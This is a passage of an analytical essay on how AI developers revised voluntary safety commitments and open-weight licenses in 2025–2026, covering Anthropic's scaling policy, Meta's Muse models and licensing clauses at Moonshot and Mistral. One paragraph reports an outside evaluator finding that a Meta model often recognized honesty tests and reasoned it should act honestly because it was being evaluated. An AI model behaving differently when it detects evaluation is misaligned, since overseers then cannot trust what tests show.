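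Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the general commitment to pause. It separates Anthropic's own commitments, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights became one of the recommendations.

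Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, it will also delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

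| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Version 2 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Yes | Yes | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Same, but Anthropic notes that it may pause in others |
| Exception because of competitors | Extreme emergency | A rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No separate exception, since the promise to delay already depends on rivals | Same |
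| Safeguards for much more dangerous models | Promised, but largely undefined | Promised, but largely undefined | Mostly recommendations for the industry | Same |
| Promised regardless of rivals | Everything, outside an emergency | Nothing, strictly speaking | ASL-3 protections, Risk Reports, a Roadmap, internal oversight | Same, with some changes to oversight |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals were careless, and now begins with looser ones, which it tightens if rivals are careful or far behind. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it admits will often be the case. Version 2 kept the strict rule in place until Anthropic had grounds to relax it, while version 3 lets Anthropic continue until it has good evidence that it should wait. Under version 3, one careless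 competitor is also enough to cancel Anthropic's promise to match the others.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, lists the changes, which strengthen some commitments and weaken others. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, the power to require outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports. But it also now has to give the complete reports to only 200 or more employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, and it reworded its threshold for AI research so that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

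### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) explained that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Interest in Washington had moved toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the most demanding security standards, and cited a RAND report that describes its own top level as "currently not possible".

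Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, put more weight on a flaw in the policy itself. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause, which would have greatly harmed the company, so staff had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky did not think they had judged unreasonably, but he had felt the pressure to reach that conclusion. He also argued that staff respond better to an ambitious but achievable safety goal than to one that looks out of reach.

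Karnofsky's argument is better than the one about competition, because the pressure on staff would exist even if every rival were careful. But it equally supports keeping the pause and letting someone outside Anthropic decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The argument about competition explains why a company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage, but this was known before 2026. Anthropic had already foreseen dangerous competitors in version 1, and Karnofsky said that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

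### How binding the promise had seemed

Version 2.2 used the words "public commitment" in its first sentence and put the exception in a footnote. Anthropic could therefore say that the pause had always been conditional. Williams and Freund accept this, but say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct people who took it that way. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

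The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the change but appreciated the honesty, because he thought breaking the commitments openly now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. He wrote that many people now expected Anthropic's efforts to stop short of anything that seriously interfered with its business.

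Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and then became more positive. They still thought that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies might weaken their own promises without offering anything in return, and that people would be much less alarmed if Anthropic admitted high risk in a Risk Report than if it paused. But Anthropic had kept its existing protections, and its Risk Reports would cover some models that it used only internally, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. Williams and Freund wished that Anthropic had added a few inexpensive promises, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval for the release of very capable models.

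They concluded that it is better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't honor. That argument is persuasive only if Anthropic would have broken the promise. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, but nine months later it announced a partial pause.

### The threshold and the pause in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reached a threshold much like one that could have triggered the old pause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on November 10 for its planned share sale. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, which broadly means that AI's contributions have doubled the pace of AI progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written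 that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The threshold in version 3.0 closely matched the highest AI research threshold in version 2, although Anthropic has since reworded it twice. Under version 2, Anthropic would have had to pause at that threshold unless it had much stronger security or used its exception for competitors. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold mainly commits the company to work on its Roadmap goals and to get an outside review if it heavily redacts a Risk Report.

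METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had looked at the question shortly before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public can't easily check either conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

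Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in training. Amodei had already called on the industry to slow down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because he thought AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer.

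These actions resemble what Anthropic promised in 2023 and withdrew in February, but they are narrower than a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He described Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps that it hoped to formalize over time. A prediction based on version 3 alone that Anthropic would never hold back a model would have been wrong. But a company can end a voluntary pause more easily than one required by its published policy, because it doesn't have to explain why it is departing from its own rules.

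### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, other leading developers had also tied their safety promises to the behavior of rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's current terms because OpenAI would have to take these steps before loosening its requirements.

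Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is closer to Anthropic's version 3. Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, defines danger partly by comparison with rivals' models. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophe scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk. If another company's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

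Four companies, including Anthropic with its October 2024 footnote, published clauses of this kind within about seven months. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but the other three already had some form of this condition in their own documents. On this point, Anthropic mostly moved its existing condition from the footnote to the main text.

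Some revisions loosened the frameworks and others tightened them. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger under its framework and left it to other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, and extended its safety reviews to some models that it used only internally. These opposite changes on much the same risk suggest that competition alone does not determine what a framework contains.

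### How well developers keep voluntary commitments

The strength of a framework's wording is weak evidence of whether a company complies with it. In one of the few systematic studies of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government from 2023 onward. The average company earned about half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which 11 of the 16 scored zero.

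Those scores measure what companies have disclosed, so a developer that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that does nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that the public can't confirm many of the promises, and weaker evidence that companies broke them.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares more of what companies do. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a company survey, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies and 33 indicators, and Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute is not neutral about AI development. It organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports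 that the institute has criticized Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. The outside panel limits the institute's influence over the grades, but the institute still chooses what to measure. Because the grades assess how good a company's practices are, a company can get a low grade while doing everything it promised.

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls, which its updates page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests named in the policy, left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and run tests in one area that were not designed to leave the required safety margin. It judged that none of these had added much risk. It responded to the shortfalls by relaxing several of the rules, extending the testing interval from three months to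 six and dropping the fixed margin. That may have been sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, but it means that Anthropic's later compliance looks better partly because the rules are easier to meet.

Anthropic has also met several commitments since February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, about six months after the first one. METR reviewed part of it in depth before Anthropic had declared that any threshold requiring such a review had been met. By April Anthropic had launched the experimental security projects on its Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, Anthropic met its goal of building an automated system that could match what hundreds of outside participants, working for rewards, could find in the way of weaknesses in its safeguards.

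Anthropic chose these goals and decided when it had met them. Still, outsiders can easily see if it misses a date on a public list, whereas they could hardly tell whether it was complying with the old pause commitment, because they would have had to know how capable its unreleased models were and whether its safeguards were good enough.

### Do safeguards already in place survive?

Version 3 suggests that developers keep the safeguards they have built and revise their promises about later ones. The earlier versions and OpenAI's framework provide further tests of this.

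| Commitment | In operation when the developer revised it? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Yes, since May 2025 | Kept them in version 3 |
| Anthropic: security against theft by hostile states | No | Made it an industry recommendation |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Never used | Dropped it |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against sophisticated insiders | Not yet | Narrowed it in May 2025 |
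| Anthropic: ASL-2 security against copying a model through its outputs | Part of the standard in force | Removed it in October 2024 |
| Anthropic: complete Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff | Yes, since February 2026 | Narrowed it in July 2026 |
| OpenAI: tracking persuasion as a severe danger | Yes, since 2023 | Ended it in April 2025 |

The pattern holds for the most expensive items. Anthropic kept the screening programs and security controls it had spent years building, and dropped promises it had not yet had to pay for. But three commitments in the table were already in force when the developer narrowed or removed them. These were tests, disclosures and parts of standards, which a company can change by editing a document. Removing a working safeguard, by contrast, takes engineering work, and customers or outside testers may notice.

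A safeguard that survives revision may also be weaker than the one the company originally promised, as Anthropic's change to insider security shows. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against any sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only the most capable insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which the few employees able to steal a model would hardly affect. That argument is reasonable, but the standard had already been made easier by the time Anthropic first had to meet it.

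There is also a selection effect, because developers build the safeguards they can afford, and those are the ones they have least reason to remove. Anthropic, for example, said that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 at reasonable cost. If competition became severe enough, the same protections might look expensive, and Anthropic could withdraw them because it has granted nobody an irrevocable right to them.

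### Where the comparison with Elastic holds

Elastic's promise was more absolute than Anthropic's. Elastic said it would "never" change its license and set out no procedure for revising that promise. Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be a living document, and the policy describes how to change it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. So Anthropic followed its own rules when it dropped the pause commitment, but those rules didn't require it to notify the public in advance or hold a public vote.

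Elastic added a footnote to its old page to say that circumstances had changed, while Anthropic had warned readers in a footnote of a possible exception more than a year before it used that argument. Anthropic was also more open about the change. It wrote at length about what had failed and kept the earlier versions of its commitments on its website, whereas Elastic did not mention its promise when it announced the new license.

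Elastic and Anthropic gave similar reasons in different words. Both blamed competitors, and both had known about much of the problem when they made their promises. Amazon was already selling hosted Elasticsearch in 2018, and Anthropic already had well-funded rivals in 2023. By the time they revised their promises, both companies stood to lose more by keeping them, as in the rule for when a company benefits from abandoning open terms.

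Elastic's license change restricted what a rival could do with its product. Most users could carry on as before, and customers could compare the new license with the alternatives before deciding whether to upgrade. Anthropic loosened limits on itself because its rivals had not accepted similar ones. But if that leads to a dangerous release, the harm could fall on people who never used Claude.

### What could take the place of a fork

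Users who disliked Elastic's new terms could get nearly the same software from Amazon under the old terms. People who valued Anthropic's pause commitment had no comparable alternative, but several groups can put some pressure on a developer that loosens its rules.

Employees who leave an AI company come closest to forking it, because they take their knowledge with them. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which put more emphasis on safety. They had to build their own models from scratch, while OpenAI continued developing its own. Within five years, Anthropic had faced the same competitive pressure and loosened its own safety policy. A group that leaves Anthropic today would need far more money to reach the frontier, and might end up in the same position.

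Staff can also influence a developer by choosing where to work. Amodei says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story, but it is plausible because experienced AI researchers are scarce. Their influence is probably greatest over practices that disrupt a company little, since it can more easily lose a few recruits than stop training for six months.

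A stricter competitor helps less in AI safety than in software licensing. A company that moves from Elasticsearch to OpenSearch gets the full benefit of the open license, whatever Elastic does next, but a customer who moves from a careless AI developer to a careful one is still exposed to the careless developer's models, as is everyone else. The careful developer can take revenue from the careless one and show that a safeguard is practical. Under version 3, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it costs about the same or less, but has not promised to delay a release to do so.

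Customers have the same problem. They may insist on protection for their own data, because a leak would hurt them directly. But a company that buys an AI model to write software gains very little from the seller's promise to pause, and might prefer a better model sooner. Regulators don't have this problem, because they can impose a limit on all developers in their jurisdiction at once, which also answers much of Anthropic's objection to acting alone.

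Unlike a copy of Elasticsearch, a copy of Anthropic's pause commitment does nothing unless the people who control the training agree to follow it. Version 2.2 of the policy is still on Anthropic's website, and another company could adopt it word for word, but that company would be promising to pause its own training. The people who control Anthropic's training now work under version 3. Anyone can still compare the old text with what Anthropic did after it reached the AI research threshold in November, but nobody can use it to make Anthropic pause.

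## How AI developers have changed the terms of open-weight releases

A developer that stops publishing model weights can't recall the ones it has already published, just as Elastic could not take back version 7.10.2. Changes to open-weight releases therefore match Elastic's license change more closely than Anthropic's abandoned pause does, and Meta's changes are the closest match. Meta promoted open models for years, closed its best one in April 2026, and by October was publishing large models again under a license that restricts who may host them.

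### Why Meta could afford to be open

Meta gave its first Llama model only to researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked the weights on March 3. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a license that let most companies use it commercially. According to VentureBeat, people had downloaded Llama models 1.2 billion times by early 2026.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for open models in a public letter in July 2024. He argued they would spread the benefits of AI more widely and would be safer because more people could examine them. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps already depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He said Meta could afford to give its models away because, unlike the developers of closed models, it did not make its money by selling access to them.

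That last point separated Meta from Elastic. Elastic sold hosted search, so it might have won any customer who chose Amazon's version. Meta made its money from advertising and lost almost nothing when a cloud company hosted Llama. In the earlier rule for when a vendor abandons open terms, the share of hosting revenue that Meta could win back was close to zero, because it had no hosted product. But this argument for openness would hold only as long as Meta stayed out of hosting.

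Meta did not make a promise as absolute as Elastic's "never". In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it built, and that it would hold a model back if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Developers who assumed that every successor to Llama would be open were therefore relying on Meta's general attitude and its record.

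### The closed Muse Spark and the return to open weights

The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. Meta later admitted that it had used special, unreleased versions of the model to get better benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work that summer and hired Alexandr Wang to lead it. The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, without releasing the weights.

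Muse Spark scored 52 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the two leading models. The timing fits Simon Phipps's "rights ratchet", since Meta stopped sharing its best model as soon as it again had one worth charging for. But in Phipps's account, openness has already won the company its market, and Llama was losing ground to Chinese models despite its downloads. VentureBeat also reported a different explanation from some developers, that Meta had little reason to continue a strategy that had just failed.

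On the day of the launch, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and Wang spoke of plans to open future versions. Neither is quoted as naming a model, a date or a license.

In July, Meta began selling outside developers access to Muse Spark, a business Zuckerberg had said Meta was not in. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Zuckerberg said the price was roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models, Quartz (2026) reported, and Meta said it would not offer the model through outside platforms.

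A month later, on August 10, Meta moved back toward openness by releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a laptop, which it had trained to imitate the larger Muse Spark. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed its "clean" Apache 2.0 license as an improvement on Llama's. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) noted that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

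Meta launched Muse Wonder on October 12 and said that it matched ChatGPT and Claude. That day, Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Three days later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which was no longer its most advanced model, as Muse Spark Open, and kept Wonder closed.

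Meta kept the literal terms of its August promise, but a developer could easily have expected it to open its best model, or to release the weights under Apache 2.0, like Glimmer's. Meta instead opened its second-best model under a custom license. Elastic's 2018 promise could also be read narrowly or broadly, and each company's later conduct was consistent only with the narrow reading.

The delay also had commercial value, because Muse Spark 1.2 was on sale for about ten weeks before anyone else could host it. This is somewhat like the delay in the Business Source License, although Meta had promised an earlier date and more restrictive terms.

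### What the Muse Model License restricts

Meta's Muse Model License mainly restricts companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software. A company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and has grossed more than $20 million over 12 months. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

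This license is the equivalent, for weights, of a source-available software license. Its restriction on hosting and its bans on military and infrastructure use violate the Open Source Initiative's rule against limiting fields of endeavor. Meta says only that the terms "allow many developers to use the model for free".

Most of these terms were already in Llama's licenses, which required a "Built with" label and forbade military and infrastructure uses. Those licenses required a separate agreement only from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users, which meant a few of the world's largest technology companies. The new threshold of $20 million in yearly revenue is low for a cloud business, so it affects far more companies. Meta used to exclude its biggest rivals, whatever they wanted to do with the model, and now restricts almost everyone who would compete with its hosted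 service.

Elastic's hosting restriction has the same target, but Elastic License 2.0 has no revenue threshold, so even a start-up with one customer may not offer hosted Elasticsearch unless Elastic agrees. Under Meta's terms, that start-up can host Muse Spark Open freely until its revenue passes Meta's threshold. However, Elastic does not restrict what users may search for, so a power company may use Elasticsearch to monitor the electricity grid. Using Muse Spark Open for that would break Meta's terms.

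Meta also lined up hosts before the launch, including Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten, Modal and Nebius. It also listed OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, three months after saying it would not use outside platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the weights for download through their cloud services. Elastic too wanted paid partnerships with cloud companies, and had them with Google and Microsoft, so for both vendors the license is partly a way to get hosts to negotiate.

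Those hosts' payments to Meta, if any, are not public, but their prices give a small clue. The day after the release, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens, the same prices Meta had charged for Muse Spark in July. The hosts may simply have started from the prices customers already knew. But independent companies with different machines would not usually arrive at the same two prices, and an agreement giving Meta a share of the revenue could help explain the match.

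Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host spends $3.50 to produce a million output tokens. If it owes no fee, it can charge $4.00, undercut Meta by 6 percent and still make 50 cents. If it owes Meta 15 percent of its revenue, it keeps $3.40 of the $4.00 and loses 10 cents, but it makes 11 cents if it matches Meta's price of $4.25. A modest fee would stop this host from competing on price, even if the agreement had no term about price. Price lists from the following month or two would be better evidence than one day's, since hosts that owe no fee should start to undercut one another.

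### How closely Meta's reversal resembles Elastic's

Both companies restricted hosting by others after they had begun to earn money from it themselves. Elastic's hosted service was already a growing part of its revenue. Meta's was new, but Meta released a model whose license restricted rival sellers only three months after it started selling access to Muse Spark. The timing is more than a coincidence, because Zuckerberg had given the lack of such a business as one reason Meta could be open in his 2024 letter. Rival sellers had been harmless to Meta until it began selling access itself.

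Elastic and Meta also both returned to open releases when they needed developers again. Elastic did so while trying to win users for vector search. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta also wanted support in Washington, where Zuckerberg was presenting American open models as the answer to China's. Meta returned after four months and Elastic after more than three and a half years, perhaps because AI developers can switch models much faster than a company can replace its search engine.

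Elastic and Meta gave users different things when they returned to open licensing. Elastic put the source code of its main product under an open-source license, the AGPLv3. Meta put a small model under an open-source license and a large model under a restrictive one, and kept its best model to itself. Meta's approach looks more like Elastic's open core business model of 2018.

A bigger difference is what users stood to lose. Neither company withdrew anything it had released, and a Meta spokesperson said in April that the existing Llama models would stay available. But Elastic changed the terms of a program that customers were already running and needed to keep updated, so they faced a choice about the next security fix. Muse Spark was a new model, so nobody's product depended on it when Meta launched it closed, though Llama's users lost a successor they had hoped for. Muse Spark also moved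 in the opposite direction from Elasticsearch, since it began closed and later became available for download.

### How far safety explains the closed models

Meta has a security reason for withholding a model, which Elastic never had for restricting a search engine. According to Kitson, Wang said in October that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. When a model runs only on Meta's machines, Meta can screen requests, block users and repair a flaw for everyone at once, but it loses these controls when it publishes the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release so that, according to Riley, the model would remain safe without the guardrails of Meta's own services.

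VentureBeat reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that the April version of Muse Spark often recognized tests of its honesty and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta decided that this should not block the release. That decision is defensible for a hosted model, because the company can watch how the model behaves with real users and correct it. The tests matter more for downloadable weights, and Meta published Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report was available.

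Safety is hard to establish as the explanation because commercial interest would lead to almost the same behavior. A company that wants to sell its best model will keep it closed until it has a better one, and so will a company that worries about its most capable model. Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, according to Kitson, so outsiders can't judge how much more dangerous it might be. Zuckerberg's remarks don't support the safety explanation either, since he suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

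Meta's next steps with Wonder could show whether it delayed releasing the weights for commercial or safety reasons. If it publishes them soon after launching a stronger closed model, without reporting any new safeguard, the delay was probably commercial, since Wonder would be no less dangerous than before. If Meta keeps Wonder closed even after the model stops making money, and can point to a particular ability it considers dangerous, safety becomes the better explanation. Performance, the other reason Wang gave, is too vague to test.

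European law may also influence release terms. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Kitson describes Meta's release strategy as consistent with these rules. That seems right for Muse Glimmer but doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because a license that restricts hosting and forbids whole categories of use is unlikely to count as open source. A model of that size may also well fall under the systemic-risk rules, whatever its license.

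### License changes at other developers

Meta changed direction unusually often, but other developers also loosened or tightened the terms of their open-weight models over the same two years. The table compares each new model with an earlier one from the same developer. "Stated" marks a reason the developer gave, and "inferred" marks one that the circumstances suggest.

| Developer and models | Old terms | New terms | Reason |
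|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: V3 (December 2024) to R1 (January 2025) | Custom license with banned uses | Looser: MIT | Stated: developers found a non-standard license hard to understand |
| Alibaba: Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) to Qwen3 (April 2025) | Custom license; separate agreement above 100 million monthly users | Looser: Apache 2.0 | Inferred: wider adoption |
| OpenAI: its GPT models since 2020 to gpt-oss (August 2025) | Closed | Looser: Apache 2.0 | Stated: developers could run and adapt the models themselves |
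| Mistral: Large 2 (July 2024) to Large 3 (December 2025) | Research use only, unless the user bought a license | Looser: Apache 2.0 | Inferred: competition from Chinese open models |
| Mistral: Devstral (May 2025) to Devstral 2 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Tighter: no rights for companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | Inferred: sales of licenses to large companies |
| Google: Gemma 3 (March 2025) to Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Custom terms with banned uses | Looser: Apache 2.0 | Stated: feedback from developers |
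| Moonshot: Kimi K2 (July 2025) to Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Large companies had to display the model's name | Tighter: separate agreement for hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Inferred: a share of cloud companies' revenue |

Five of the seven changes loosened the terms. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the ratio is weak evidence about developers in general, but it does show that some open-weight licenses have loosened even as models have become more valuable. Competition probably explains much of the loosening. In April 2025 Simon Willison wrote that Llama's license had become a liability because good alternatives now existed and the license was just restrictive enough to make people choose them. Within 16 months Google and Meta had both released models under Apache 2.0.

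Moonshot instead made its terms stricter, and its new license is the one most similar to Meta's. The Kimi K2 license, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, was the MIT License with an added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the words "Kimi K2". Moonshot used the same condition for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. For Kimi K3, it dropped the reference to MIT and included a hosting clause, which Willison (2026) quotes. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, has revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

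Moonshot lowered the revenue threshold and set a stricter requirement for companies that cross it. The old threshold works out at $240 million a year, twelve times the new one, and companies above it only had to add a label. The newsletter Interconnected called the new figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Read literally, the clause is also broader than Meta's. A hosting company over the threshold would need Moonshot's permission even to use K3 as a coding assistant for its own engineers, whereas Riley describes Meta's requirement as applying to companies that sell the model.

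Meta's license came out 80 days after Moonshot's, with the same threshold measured over the same period. The match suggests that hosting restrictions for models are becoming standard, much as source-available licenses spread from MongoDB to other database vendors after 2018, though it doesn't prove that Meta copied the clause.

Willison notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never open source in its own materials, which avoids the complaint that the Open Source Initiative made about Elastic. Moonshot first released K3 only on its own platform, on July 16, and then released the weights on July 27, as it had said it would.

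The restriction matters more for K3 than the equivalent one does for Elasticsearch. Most companies can run their own copy of a search engine, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run it on their own machines. Nearly everyone else benefits from the open weights only if a cloud company hosts K3, and that company needs Moonshot's agreement. According to the same report, Moonshot was seeking revenue-sharing deals with large American technology companies and had reportedly signed some with smaller platforms. Even with the clause, seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

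Mistral, the French developer, restricted users instead of hosts. It released Devstral 2, a model for writing software, under what it calls a modified MIT license, which gives no rights to companies whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month. The exclusion also covers employees of those companies and applies to anything other people build from the model. On the same day, Mistral released a smaller version, Devstral Small 2, under the standard Apache 2.0 license. A week earlier, it had loosened the terms of its largest general model.

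The revenue clauses sound alike, but they affect different companies:

| Company and use | Elastic License 2.0 | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open | Devstral 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with $1 billion in yearly revenue, in its own online shop | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with a label | Needs an agreement |
| Start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue, selling hosted access | Needs an agreement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
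| Cloud company with $500 million in yearly revenue, selling hosted access | Needs an agreement | Needs an agreement | Needs an agreement | Needs an agreement |

Elastic's restriction depends on what a company does with the software, and Mistral's depends on how large the company is. Moonshot's and Meta's restrictions depend on both. Their approach spares small hosts, which bring users and publicity to a new model, and charges the companies that could take significant revenue from the developer. It also gives small hosts a reason to limit their growth, because a business with $19 million in revenue may need to renegotiate the right to sell its main product in the year it grows.

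### Who loosens and who tightens

Whether a developer loosened or tightened its terms seems to depend on how it makes money. Google and Alibaba sell cloud computing and much else, so a free model can bring them business even when another company hosts it. OpenAI gave away models weaker than the ones it sells. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its research. Moonshot and Mistral depend much more on revenue from their own models, and they wrote the two strictest clauses in the table. Meta's position was similar to Google's until July 2026, when it began selling access to its models and became somewhat more like Moonshot.

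This resembles the difference between Elastic, which depended on one product, and Amazon, which could give OpenSearch away because it made money from hosting. One exception is Z.ai, a Chinese company whose main business is its models, which was releasing them under the MIT License in July 2025. Mistral's Large 3 is an exception within a single company. Several of the inferred reasons in the table are guesses about revenue, so they can't be used as evidence that revenue explains the pattern. Better evidence would come from developers whose business changes. If Alibaba began to depend on selling access to Qwen and kept Apache 2.0 for its strongest models, the explanation would look much weaker.

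A license also shows only part of how open a developer is, because it covers only the models the developer releases. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba use some of the most permissive licenses available, but Google keeps its Gemini models closed, OpenAI keeps its main GPT models closed, and Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Moonshot released its flagship, K3, under one of the most restrictive licenses in the group. A hospital that wants to run a strong model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building is better served by K3 than by a much weaker model under an Apache license. A small company that wants to build and resell a product without asking permission may prefer the weaker model.

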